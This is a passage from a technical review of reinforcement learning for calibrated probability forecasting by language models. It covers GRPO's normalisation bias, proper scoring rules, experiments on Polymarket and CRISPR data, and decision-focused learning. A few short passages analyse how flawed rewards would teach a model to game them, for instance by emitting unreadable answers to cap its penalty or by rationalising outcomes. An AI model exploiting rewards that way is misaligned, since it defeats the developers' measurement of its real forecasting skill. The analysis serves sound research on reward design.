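Without the division, the advantages nearly cancel over many such days, and the small remainder favours the honest forecast of 35%. The division gives the lowest forecast a large positive advantage on average and the highest a large negative one, so the model's forecasts drift below the correct value.

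### Why the division undoes properness

Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around m, the true probability is p, and one forecast lies a small distance d above the cluster. If the event happens, this forecast beats the group's average by about 2(1 − m)d. If it does not, the forecast falls short by about 2md. Its average advantage is

p × 2(1 − m)d − (1 − p) × 2md = 2(p − m)d.

This is positive when the cluster is too low, negative when it is too high and zero when m = p, so training moves the forecasts towards the true probability and stops there.

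Now let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − m)s if the event happens and 2ms if it does not. Dividing by these turns the two advantages into d/s and −d/s, and the average becomes

p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1)d/s.

Because the cluster's position m has dropped out, a higher forecast always has the advantage when p is above 0.5, and a lower one when p is below 0.5, even if the forecasts are already too extreme. The forecasts therefore keep drifting until they reach 0 or 1.

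The Brier score keeps forecasts at 35% because floods, though rarer than dry days, produce larger differences in reward. Around 35%, moving a forecast by one point changes the score by about 0.013 when the flood comes and 0.007 when it doesn't, which exactly offsets the odds of 35 to 65. The division makes both changes equal, so the dry days, being more common, push the forecast down to 0%. The river town would then get a forecast of 0% every morning and never protect itself. Training on the plain distance between forecast and outcome would have the same effect, and so would rewarding the hit rate of answers drawn at random.

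Switching to another smooth, strictly proper score does not help. For the log score, the two changes in reward are proportional to 1/m and 1/(1 − m), and the division removes those factors too. The same step erased the size of the penalties in He and colleagues' experiments with confidence targets.

The derivation assumes that the forecasts lie close together. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated the advantages for an event with a 70% chance. When the forecasts were spread evenly between 1% and 99%, the division caused little bias, because the scores varied equally under both outcomes. The bias appeared as the forecasts gathered near 70% and grew as they moved higher. A model can therefore improve for a while under standard GRPO before its calibration deteriorates.

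### Tests on random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a minimal model on artificial data with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category a random rate between 0 and 1, and used that rate as the probability that each question in the category had the answer yes. The model was a table that listed, for each category, how likely it was to state each whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Training adjusted these likelihoods, using the log score as the reward.

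They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from a real biological experiment. Researchers had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. Given a gene and a pattern of cell activity, the model had to state the probability that turning down the gene would strongly affect the pattern. The test covered genes the model had not seen in training, and half of the test cases were strong effects.

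Bereket and Leskovec compared four algorithms: GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation, GRPO without it, PPO, and RLOO. PPO uses a critic's prediction as its baseline, while RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Artificial data: ECE | AUC | Hit rate | CRISPR data: ECE | AUC | Hit rate |
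|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial data, standard GRPO pushed the model's forecasts for every category to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. A model that outputs only those two numbers and is right 75.1% of the time has an ECE of 0.239, matching the table. The model also discriminated less well, because it gave the same forecast to a category with a rate of 5% as to one with 45%. The hit rate was the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

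The CRISPR comparison somewhat understates how well standard GRPO can do. The model's validation score began to fall early in training, but the researchers evaluated a late version to see where the forecasts would settle. Stopping at the best validation score would have produced a better model. The experiments also ruled out clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit the size of each update, as a cause of the poor calibration. On the artificial data, calibration hardly changed even with very tight clipping.

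### Training on news questions

Both of those experiments used the log score, but *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, published in final form in December 2025, used the Brier score and real forecasting questions. The researchers started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. In a larger run they added 100,000 questions generated by a language model from sources such as news articles. They used the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeating them taught the model what had happened instead of how to forecast.

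With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the forecasts with standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered 0.000.

Dropping the division caused a different problem, with some answers switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence or breaking down into fragments. The researchers attribute this to large, noisy datasets and to rewards that fail to separate valid forecasts from invalid ones. For the larger run, they added penalties for nonsense, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

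They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and does not divide the result. In their version, the model learns the baseline during training. The table shows results on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question resolved. The two trained models come from the larger run. OpenAI's o1 was the company's leading reasoning model when the project began.

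| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts pooled | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax and modified GRPO performed similarly when neither divided by the standard deviation. ReMax's lead over o1 was statistically significant, but part of it may have come from pooling seven forecasts, which usually lowers a Brier score. The market was far more accurate than any of the models.

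Although their Brier scores were worse than the market's, the models made money against it in a simulation. For each question, the program bought one share of whichever outcome, yes or no, the model considered underpriced. The share cost the market price plus one cent for fees and paid $1 if that outcome occurred. ReMax made $52 on $433 of purchases and modified GRPO made $54 on $428, a return of about 12% each, while o1 made $39. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions with a market price between 40 and 60 cents. Where the market was confident, ReMax's bets did no better than chance. The original model also made a profit overall, so the simulated market may have been fairly easy to beat.

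### Unreadable forecasts

A model that answers in fragments sometimes gives no number, but the program must still assign a reward. In training, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gives an unreadable forecast a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. In testing, it gives 0.25, the score for answering 50%.

The milder rule is reasonable for testing, where a missing forecast gives a user about as much information as "50%" does. In training, it would let the model limit its penalty to 0.25 by writing an unreadable answer. If the true probability is p, a readable forecast q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is worse than 0.25 whenever q is further from p than 50% is. For example, if p is 35% and the model states 1%, its expected score is 0.34. An unreadable answer would score better, so training would reinforce writing one.

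An honest forecaster gains nothing by giving an unreadable answer, since its expected score, p(1 − p), is never more than 0.25. But models are usually overconfident when training begins, and on questions close to even, almost any mistake in the probability gives a forecast a worse expected score than an unreadable answer. The result would resemble the collapse into abstention that Che and colleagues studied. If unreadable answers score 1 instead, every readable forecast does better except one that is certain and wrong, which also scores 1.

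Other teams have made the same choice in training. Bereket and Leskovec scored an unreadable answer as if the model had given what happened a 1% chance, the lowest probability it could state. *AlphaBet* uses a form of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes and runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). An unusable forecast gets 2, plus a separate penalty for breaking the required format.

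### Questions with more than two outcomes

*AlphaBet*, published in autumn 2026, extends the analysis of GRPO's division to questions with any number of outcomes. It proves that without the division, the average update points in the same direction as an update on the proper score itself, for groups of any size. With the division and a large group, the update pulls towards a different forecast. In that forecast, each outcome's probability is its true probability divided by the standard deviation that the group's scores would have if that outcome occurred, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%.

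When the true probability is 35% and forecasts cluster around 35%, this formula gives a target of 22%. Once the forecasts reach 22%, the target is 14%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

With three or more outcomes, the distortion can take forms other than overconfidence. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model's attempts differ almost entirely in how they split probability between the first two. Their Brier scores then vary least if the third candidate wins, so dividing by their spread gives that outcome the most extra weight. The target becomes roughly 33%, 13% and 53%, which makes the least likely candidate the favourite. *AlphaBet* also proves that the target is always more extreme than the true probabilities if the scores vary less under likelier outcomes.

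Its experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched a news archive before forecasting Polymarket events, most of which had several possible outcomes. The researchers trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division, and tested the four versions on 230 later events. The table covers all 3,188 forecasts, including unreadable ones. Before training, the model had a Brier score of 0.731.

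| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unreadable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Training with the division on either proper score left the model with a worse Brier score than it had at the start. Unreadable answers account for about half of the gap between the versions with and without the division under the Brier reward, and for none of it under the log reward. On the questions and attempts where both versions gave a usable forecast, removing the division still improved both scores significantly but did not significantly change accuracy. By Murphy's split, most of the damage was in calibration error rather than discrimination, and the forecasts were too extreme, as in the yes-or-no experiments.

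The full system, trained for longer without the division, reached a Brier score of 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. To see where the improvement came from, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave both sets to several models. The articles found after training lowered Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. With the articles held fixed, using the trained model instead of the original lowered the score by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that the division damages.

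The log reward in these experiments also had a small flaw. To keep it finite, the program treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. *AlphaBet* shows that this makes the score improper for extreme probabilities. If an outcome has a true chance of 0.05%, a forecaster who states zero gets the same score as an honest one when it happens, and a slightly higher score when it doesn't. The Brier score doesn't need a floor because it is always finite.

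### The noise in a single outcome

Removing the division corrects the average update, but a single update can still point the wrong way. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around 30% on days when the true chance of high water is 35%. The forecasts should rise by five points, but on 65% of those days the water stays low and the update lowers them. By the formulas above, the average advantage of a slightly higher forecast is 2 × 0.05 × d, while its standard deviation from day to day is 2 × 0.48 × d, nearly ten times as large. It takes about 90 such days for the standard error of the average to shrink to the size of the average itself, and about 360 for it to shrink to half that size. Drawing more attempts per day doesn't reduce this noise, because they all share one outcome.

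If the program could compare each forecast with the true probability, the reward −(q − p)² would produce the same average update as the Brier score, without the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation would also be harmless. A given group would have only one possible set of rewards, so the division would change the size of the update but not its direction. This is why the step caused little concern in mathematics, where each problem has a fixed answer.

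*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, tried to measure how much this noise impairs learning, using school arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B received a reward based on its distance from the correct answer, and it learned to answer correctly about 75% of the time. For a second version, the program treated the correct answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no at that chance, and scored the model against 100 for yes or 0 for no. That version was correct about 65% of the time. A third version, rewarded only for using the right format, was correct about 67.5% of the time, so rewards from random outcomes worked no better than rewards for format alone.

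That comparison exaggerates the noise. Levy used standard GRPO, which includes the division. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets leaving it in and says it weakens the results from training on outcomes. The division pushes the stated number towards 0 or 100 even when the noise averages zero, and the test counted any such number as wrong.

In a separate experiment, Levy trained models on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. These models settled on 50% for every question. Levy blames noise, though the same caveat about the division applies. Xu and colleagues also warn in their survey that rewards based only on outcomes can, in some setups, lead models to report base rates. A noisy reward can thus lead to hedging as well as overconfidence, because a model that can't find a reliable link between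 evidence and outcomes can do no better than give one safe number for every question.

Market prices are a less noisy target. Levy rewarded small models for matching the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. Given the same short news summaries, the trained models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. The reward measures agreement with the market, so a model trained this way would also learn the market's errors. Xu and colleagues list thin trading and herding among the causes of such errors.

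*AlphaBet* trains a model to forecast the same event on several dates, which turned its 1,028 training events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. A model trained on all of them had a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for one trained on a single date per event with the same number of updates. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead (0.072) and smallest in the last three days (0.017). The extra dates show the model how evidence develops, but they don't average out luck in the outcome, because every forecast of an event is scored against the same result.

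### When training spoils the reasoning

In American football, a program can estimate a team's true probability of winning at any point in a game from the records of many past teams in a similar position, with a similar score and time remaining. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state the probability that the team with the ball would win. Calibration got worse when they scored each forecast by its Brier score against the result of the game.

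They identify two causes. The noise in a single result pulled the model towards whichever team happened to win, and training on the final number made the reasoning before it incoherent. GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. If an underdog wins, training reinforces everything in the attempts that gave it the highest probability, including bad arguments and irrelevant remarks. Xu and colleagues describe a related danger, that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened.

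To deal with the noise, Singh and colleagues replaced the result of the game with the share of past teams that had won from a similar position. To protect the reasoning, they tried having the model state a probability without any written reasoning, and also having it reason as usual while the training algorithm adjusted only the final number. Ma and colleagues' DCPO also separates the reasoning from the final number, but it still trains the reasoning on whether the answer is right.

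The model that stated its probability directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading large model without special training. Its Brier score only matched those of the large model and a simple table of past win rates, and was slightly worse than the market's. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's advantage to live information about the game that the other forecasters lacked. The model's reward came from past win rates, so it is not surprising that it did about as well as the table, but training a language model this way without ruining its calibration is an achievement.

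The remedy depends on having many comparable cases. The river town could base such a reward on years of gauge readings by counting how often floods followed similar mornings, but nobody can do the same for the next prime minister of Ukraine. The choice of which cases count as similar also limits how good the forecasts can get. If the records leave out quarterback injuries, a model that correctly lowers a team's chance of winning because of one loses reward.

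Shielding the reasoning also prevents the model from learning to reason better from its results. *AlphaBet* instead trained every word the model wrote, including its searches, on actual outcomes. The articles the model found became more useful, even to other models. Training on outcomes can therefore improve how a model investigates a question, at least for a large model trained without this shielding. But this doesn't show that the written arguments are sound. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their calibrated models did not necessarily reason rigorously about uncertainty.

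### Correct minus probability

A small change to the correctness reward can make it act like the Brier score. Suppose the model answers "flood" or "no flood" at random according to its internal probabilities, which are the forecast. The program subtracts the probability the model had assigned to its answer from the correctness reward.

Suppose the chance of a flood is 35% and a model says "flood" 20% of the time. It earns 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 on average when it says "flood" and 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15 when it says "no flood", so training makes it say "flood" more often. Once it says "flood" 35% of the time, both answers earn zero on average and the forecast stays at 35%. The plain correctness reward would instead push the forecast to 0%.

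The general result takes one line. Let π(a) be the model's probability of giving answer a, let c(a) be 1 if a is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ∇ stand for the rate of change as the weights change. For each answer drawn, the training algorithm moves the weights by the reward times ∇log π(a), which equals ∇π(a)/π(a). Averaging over the answers multiplies each term by π(a), which cancels the denominator and leaves

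Σ (c(a) − π(a)) ∇π(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (c(a) − π(a))².

The sum on the right is the total squared error over all answers. With two answers, half of this sum is the ordinary Brier score, so the average update is the one that would improve the Brier score fastest.

The result holds only if the algorithm treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number. If it also adjusts the weights to make that number smaller, the best response on a 35% day becomes 42.5%, which is hedging. The subtracted probability must also be the one the model uses to choose its answer. If the program instead subtracted a confidence the model writes down, the model would get the highest reward by always writing 0%.

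Standard GRPO would also distort this reward. In the river town, the two possible rewards in a group always have the same size and opposite signs, so dividing by the standard deviation removes their size and leaves the plain reward for correctness.

For models that reason before answering, rewarding correct minus probability teaches calibration but doesn't encourage the model to look for better evidence. Once the final probabilities are honest, every answer earns zero on average, whatever reasoning led to it. Reasoning that separates the 5% days from the 35% days then earns no more than reasoning that ends in 20% every morning. A developer who wants both calibration and better evidence can use correct minus probability for the answer and the Brier score for the reasoning.

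When a model produces its probabilities directly, a program can compute the score and its rate of change exactly, so drawing an answer at random only adds noise. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for a model that routes court documents to the right office and can answer "none of these". The design applies proper scores directly to the model's probabilities, and the paper points out that this leads to the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, but without the random variation. The model generates no text, so it has no reasoning to train. A forecaster that searches for evidence and writes out an argument still needs reinforcement learning for those steps.

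## Choosing among proper scoring rules

A developer whose training algorithm preserves the incentive to be honest still has to choose which proper score to use. The shape of the score affects which errors the model corrects first and which remain when training ends. With unlimited data and a model able to learn the right probability for every question, the choice would make no difference, because all strictly proper scores have the same optimum, but real training stops long before reaching it.

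### How the shape of a score directs training

The table shows the penalty for three forecasts of an event that then happens.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores only slightly worse than a forecast of 10% under the Brier score, but under the log score, going from 10% to 1% adds more to the penalty than going from 50% to 10%.

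Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a formula that covers every smooth proper score. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected penalty changes with q at the rate

(q − p) × w(q),

where w(q) is the weight that the score puts on users whose decision threshold is q. The pull towards the truth is therefore the size of the error times the weight at the current forecast. Take a model that states 1% when the truth is 5%, and 46% when the truth is 50%. Both errors are four points, so the Brier score corrects them equally strongly. The log score pulls about 25 times harder on the first.

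The same weight appears in GRPO when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. In the average advantage worked out earlier, 2(p − m)d, the 2 is the Brier score's weight, and any other score replaces it with its own. A larger weight increases the average advantage and the noise from a single outcome by the same factor, so no proper score makes an outcome more informative than another proper score does. The choice of score only changes which questions dominate an update. For calibrated forecasts with the same spread between attempts, the noise at 1% is five times the noise at 50% under the log score, and a fifth of it under the Brier score.

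Large penalties for rare surprises can disrupt training. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes this in agents that work with images and text. An agent choosing among four actions received the log of the probability it had given to the right action, minus the log of one quarter. A confident right choice scored about 1.4, while giving the right action a probability of 0.1% scored about −5.5. The large penalties outweighed what the agent could learn from its correct choices, and training became unstable.

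### Why Mantic used the Brier score

The forecasting company Mantic had the same difficulty when it trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen before a given date. Mantic chose the Brier score, without GRPO's division, because training was more stable than with the log score. The post describing this work, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, was published in March 2026 by Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service Mantic used. It suggests that a bounded reward produces less variable updates, but gives no figures for the runs with the log score.

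Research agents gathered evidence for each question in advance. The model read a summary and combined several scenarios into a probability distribution for when the event would next occur. A program then calculated the chance that it would come before the deadline. Mantic tested the result on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, using a rescaled log score that gives 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. Training on the Brier score therefore improved the log score as well. Without the research and the tools for building distributions, the gain from training was 3 points instead of 7.

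Mantic has since trained an agent from a newer model, Inkling 2 Small. According to Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the agent is about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting and costs a fifteenth as much per forecast.

A public training recipe, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, also uses the Brier score. Training the open model GLM-5.3 on 1,024 questions lowered its Brier score on later events from 0.205 to 0.153. Always stating the base rate from the training questions scores 0.229. At three successive checks in the middle of training, the model's score went from 0.178 to 0.194 and then to 0.159. Swings of that size can easily hide a difference between two rewards when a developer trains only one model with each.

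### Scores that lean one way

The shape of a score can also determine whether the remaining errors are overestimates or underestimates. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tests this with rewards for an answer and a stated confidence, all of which are highest on average when the confidence is honest. RLCR's reward, correctness minus the Brier score, weights all thresholds equally. One group of alternatives gives less weight to higher thresholds, which penalizes overconfidence less than equally large underconfidence. Another uses the weight 1/(1 − c), which rises without limit as the threshold c approaches 100%. Under that reward, if an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 70% lowers the average reward by 0.055 compared with stating 50%, and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032.

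The researchers trained three small models on up to four datasets. The trained models' errors were mostly in the direction expected from the weights, with less overconfidence under rewards that penalise it more. The exception was one model on a set of maths problems, where many of its answers broke the required format.

The 1/(1 − c) weights, which punish overconfidence hardest, lowered accuracy on that same set of problems. Qwen2.5-3B got 53.1% of the easy questions right after correctness-only training but only 33.1% with these weights. On the other three datasets, the weights lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points compared with correctness-only training. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by changing the shape of the score, but has to check accuracy too.

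### Five rewards on the same questions

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues made the most direct comparison of proper scoring rules on real events in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, published in August 2026. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper scores and kept the other settings the same. They generated yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. The model read dated news summaries before forecasting. Each run had 200 steps of at most 32 questions, so no run covered the whole training set.

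Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from the beta family, which Buja and his co-authors introduced. Beta(a, b) gives a threshold c a weight proportional to

c^(a−1) × (1 − c)^(b−1).

Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If the parameters are kept equal and increased, the weight concentrates around a threshold of 50% and the score approaches the hit rate. Beta(8,8) already puts more than 96% of its weight on thresholds between 25% and 75%. Beta(2,8) puts about 86% of its weight on thresholds between 5% and 40%.

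Turtel and his co-authors drew five forecasts for each test question and scored all of them. In the table, AUC measures discrimination, and the last column gives the average response length.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
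| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

Every reward significantly improved the Brier score, by 0.013 to 0.021. The choice among the first four mattered much less, since their Brier scores differed by at most 0.0032. The ranking is also fragile, since the model trained on Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score when the team scored a single forecast per question.

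The team also trained the log and Brier versions with three random seeds each. Across these runs, the log version had a better average Brier score than the Brier version (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the same average AUC. Its advantage in calibration was larger, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. All three log runs beat all three Brier runs on the log score.

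Only Beta(8,8) clearly differed from the other rewards. Its ECE of 0.095 was worse than that of any log or Brier run and not much better than the untrained model's. The reward closest to hit rate improved calibration the least, as the theory would suggest, though this result comes from one run.

### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and his co-authors also asked where each improvement came from, using a method that Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues developed for human forecasters in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021). They illustrate it by asking whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who knows nothing more should say 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

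A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The variation in these forecasts is information because it is related to the outcome, and it lowers the Brier score to 0.125. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise, unrelated to the outcome, and raises the score to 0.25. A forecaster who sees the right toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 60% or 0%. These forecasts are biased because they average 30% instead of 25%, and their score is 0.13.

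The method estimates bias, information and noise from real forecasts by assuming that a hidden quantity sums up all the relevant evidence, and that the event happens if this quantity is above zero. The forecaster sees only a distorted version of it. Bias is the difference between the averages of the two quantities, information is their covariance, and noise is the remaining variance in the forecaster's version. The method also assumes that both quantities are normally distributed and that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A noisy forecaster therefore gives forecasts that are too extreme, and the method counts this kind of overconfidence as noise, because bias refers only to forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

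The table shows how much each part contributed to the estimated improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. Negative numbers mean the model got worse in that respect.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

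Lower bias accounted for the largest part of the gain under every reward. The trained models gave many more low-probability forecasts, and over 70% of the questions resolved no, so much of the gain probably came from learning that most events of the kind asked about don't happen.

The log and Brier rewards each improved the estimated score by about 10%, but the log reward reduced noise more, while the Brier reward added more information. The same contrast appeared across the three random seeds, with a probability above 99.9% that the Brier models had more information and more noise. That probability is less conclusive than it seems, because the method fits one set of values to each group and does not account for differences between training runs.

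The extra information may come from longer reasoning rather than directly from the shape of the score. The model trained on the Brier score wrote more than twice as much per question as the one trained on the log score, and Beta(8,8), the other reward that added a lot of information, produced the longest responses. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the team did not hold response length fixed.

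Turtel and his co-authors suggest a model with little noise for a user who acts on one forecast at a time, such as the river town deciding each morning whether to protect itself, and a noisier model with more information for someone who can combine several forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a study of geopolitical tournaments by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. The test results fit the advice to users. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the model trained on the Brier score, and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the one trained on the log score. However, combining forecasts from one model removes only the noise that differs between them, so if every forecast gives too much weight to the same misleading article, the median will too.

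The team also proposes combining models trained on different scores, whose errors might partly cancel, but has not tested this.

### Whose decisions the beta scores count

Choosing a beta score also means deciding how much each user's decisions matter. Beta(2,8) gives the river town, whose threshold is 10%, about 12 times the weight of a user whose threshold is 50%. The log score gives the town 2.8 times that user's weight, the Brier score the same weight, and Beta(8,8) less than a thousandth. Beta(2,8) also tends to treat overstating a risk more leniently than understating it. When the true probability is 35%, stating 15% loses about seven times as much expected score as stating 55%, which suits users who fear a missed event more than a false alarm.

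If training followed these weights closely, each beta reward would produce the best forecasts for its own users. We can check this because Turtel and his co-authors computed both beta scores for every model. A beta score with its sign reversed is the average decision loss of the users it counts, so lower is better.

| Reward used in training | Loss weighted by Beta(2,8) | Loss weighted by Beta(8,8) |
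|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Brier | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Spherical | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |
| Untrained | 0.1067 | 0.1297 |

Training on Beta(8,8) left users with low thresholds, which it gives almost no weight, worse off than the untrained model would have. It was also the worst of the five rewards for the users whose thresholds it weights most. For the users whose thresholds Beta(2,8) weights most, that reward ranked first when the team scored one forecast per question, but third, behind the Brier and log rewards, when the team used the median of five forecasts.

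A likely reason is that a narrow score wastes training data. When the model's forecasts for a question lie near 10%, Beta(8,8) gives them all almost the same reward, so the model learns very little from the question. Under the Brier and log scores, the model does learn from such questions, and the skill it gains at weighing evidence probably carries over to questions near 50%.

These results are weak evidence against beta scores in general. Each beta reward had one training run, on one dataset, with settings that the team did not tune separately for each reward. The log score in the comparison was also milder than the textbook one, because the program used the same 0.1% floor as *AlphaBet*, which limits the penalty to about 6.9. Levy used a lower cap of 5, equivalent to a floor of about 0.7%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the unlimited log score would have performed, and Mantic's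 experience suggests caution.

Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training. They therefore have a stake in finding that training helps, though not obviously in which score does best. The other two, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, helped to develop the split into bias, information and noise, which the paper uses to draw its clearest contrast between rewards.

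Buja and his co-authors had already worked out when tailoring a score to a threshold should help. In an artificial example, a straight line separates the cases with probabilities above any given threshold from the rest, but the line's direction changes with the threshold. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, can only produce parallel lines. Fitting it with the log score produces a compromise that suits a threshold of 50% but gets the 30% line wrong. A beta score centred on 30% gives almost exactly the right line for that threshold, but makes the lines for other thresholds less accurate.

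The effect was smaller in medical data on 724 people, some of whom had diabetes. Compared with ordinary logistic regression, a score centred on 90% significantly reduced the decision loss at a threshold of 95%. The gain at 90% was borderline, and the loss at 50% was slightly higher.

In both cases the model was too rigid to be accurate everywhere, so the score determined where it was accurate. Buja and his co-authors expected flexible models to gain less from the choice of score. A language model with 120 billion parameters is about as flexible as models get, and the beta rewards did not win on their own scores, as this argument would predict.

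## Training on the loss of a particular decision

Beta scores spread their weight over a range of users. A developer who knows who will act on the forecasts, and how much loss each mistake causes them, can train on that loss directly, which researchers call decision-focused learning. Two influential papers on it are *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022) by Elmachtoub and Grigas, and *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018) by Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe. Both consider a planner who uses predicted quantities to choose an action, such as using predicted travel times to pick the quickest route.

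In each round of training, the model makes a forecast, and a program picks the action that would be best if the forecast were right. The program then calculates the loss from that action, given what happened, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce this loss. In the river town, a forecast of 35% is above the 10% threshold, so the barriers go up and the loss is 1. A forecast of 4% is below it, so the barriers stay down, and the loss is 10 if the water rises and 0 if it doesn't.

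This loss penalizes a forecasting error only if it changes the action. If one route takes an hour longer than another, the loss is the same whether the model overestimates the gap by 10 minutes or by 20. If a model is too simple to predict everything well, training can therefore focus on the predictions that affect decisions. By Foster and Hart's argument, this loss is also a proper score, so no forecast has a lower expected loss than an honest one. For a choice between two actions, though, many dishonest forecasts do equally well.

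### The missing gradient

Most models learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work with the town's loss. On a flood day, every forecast up to 10% costs 10 and every forecast above 10% costs 1. Raising a forecast from 4% to 4.1% leaves the cost at 10, so the gradient is zero. The cost changes only at 10%, where it jumps and has no gradient. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, observe that decisions are often discrete and therefore hard to optimise directly. They distinguish the quantity a model learns to predict, which is often continuous, from the decision someone later derives from it.

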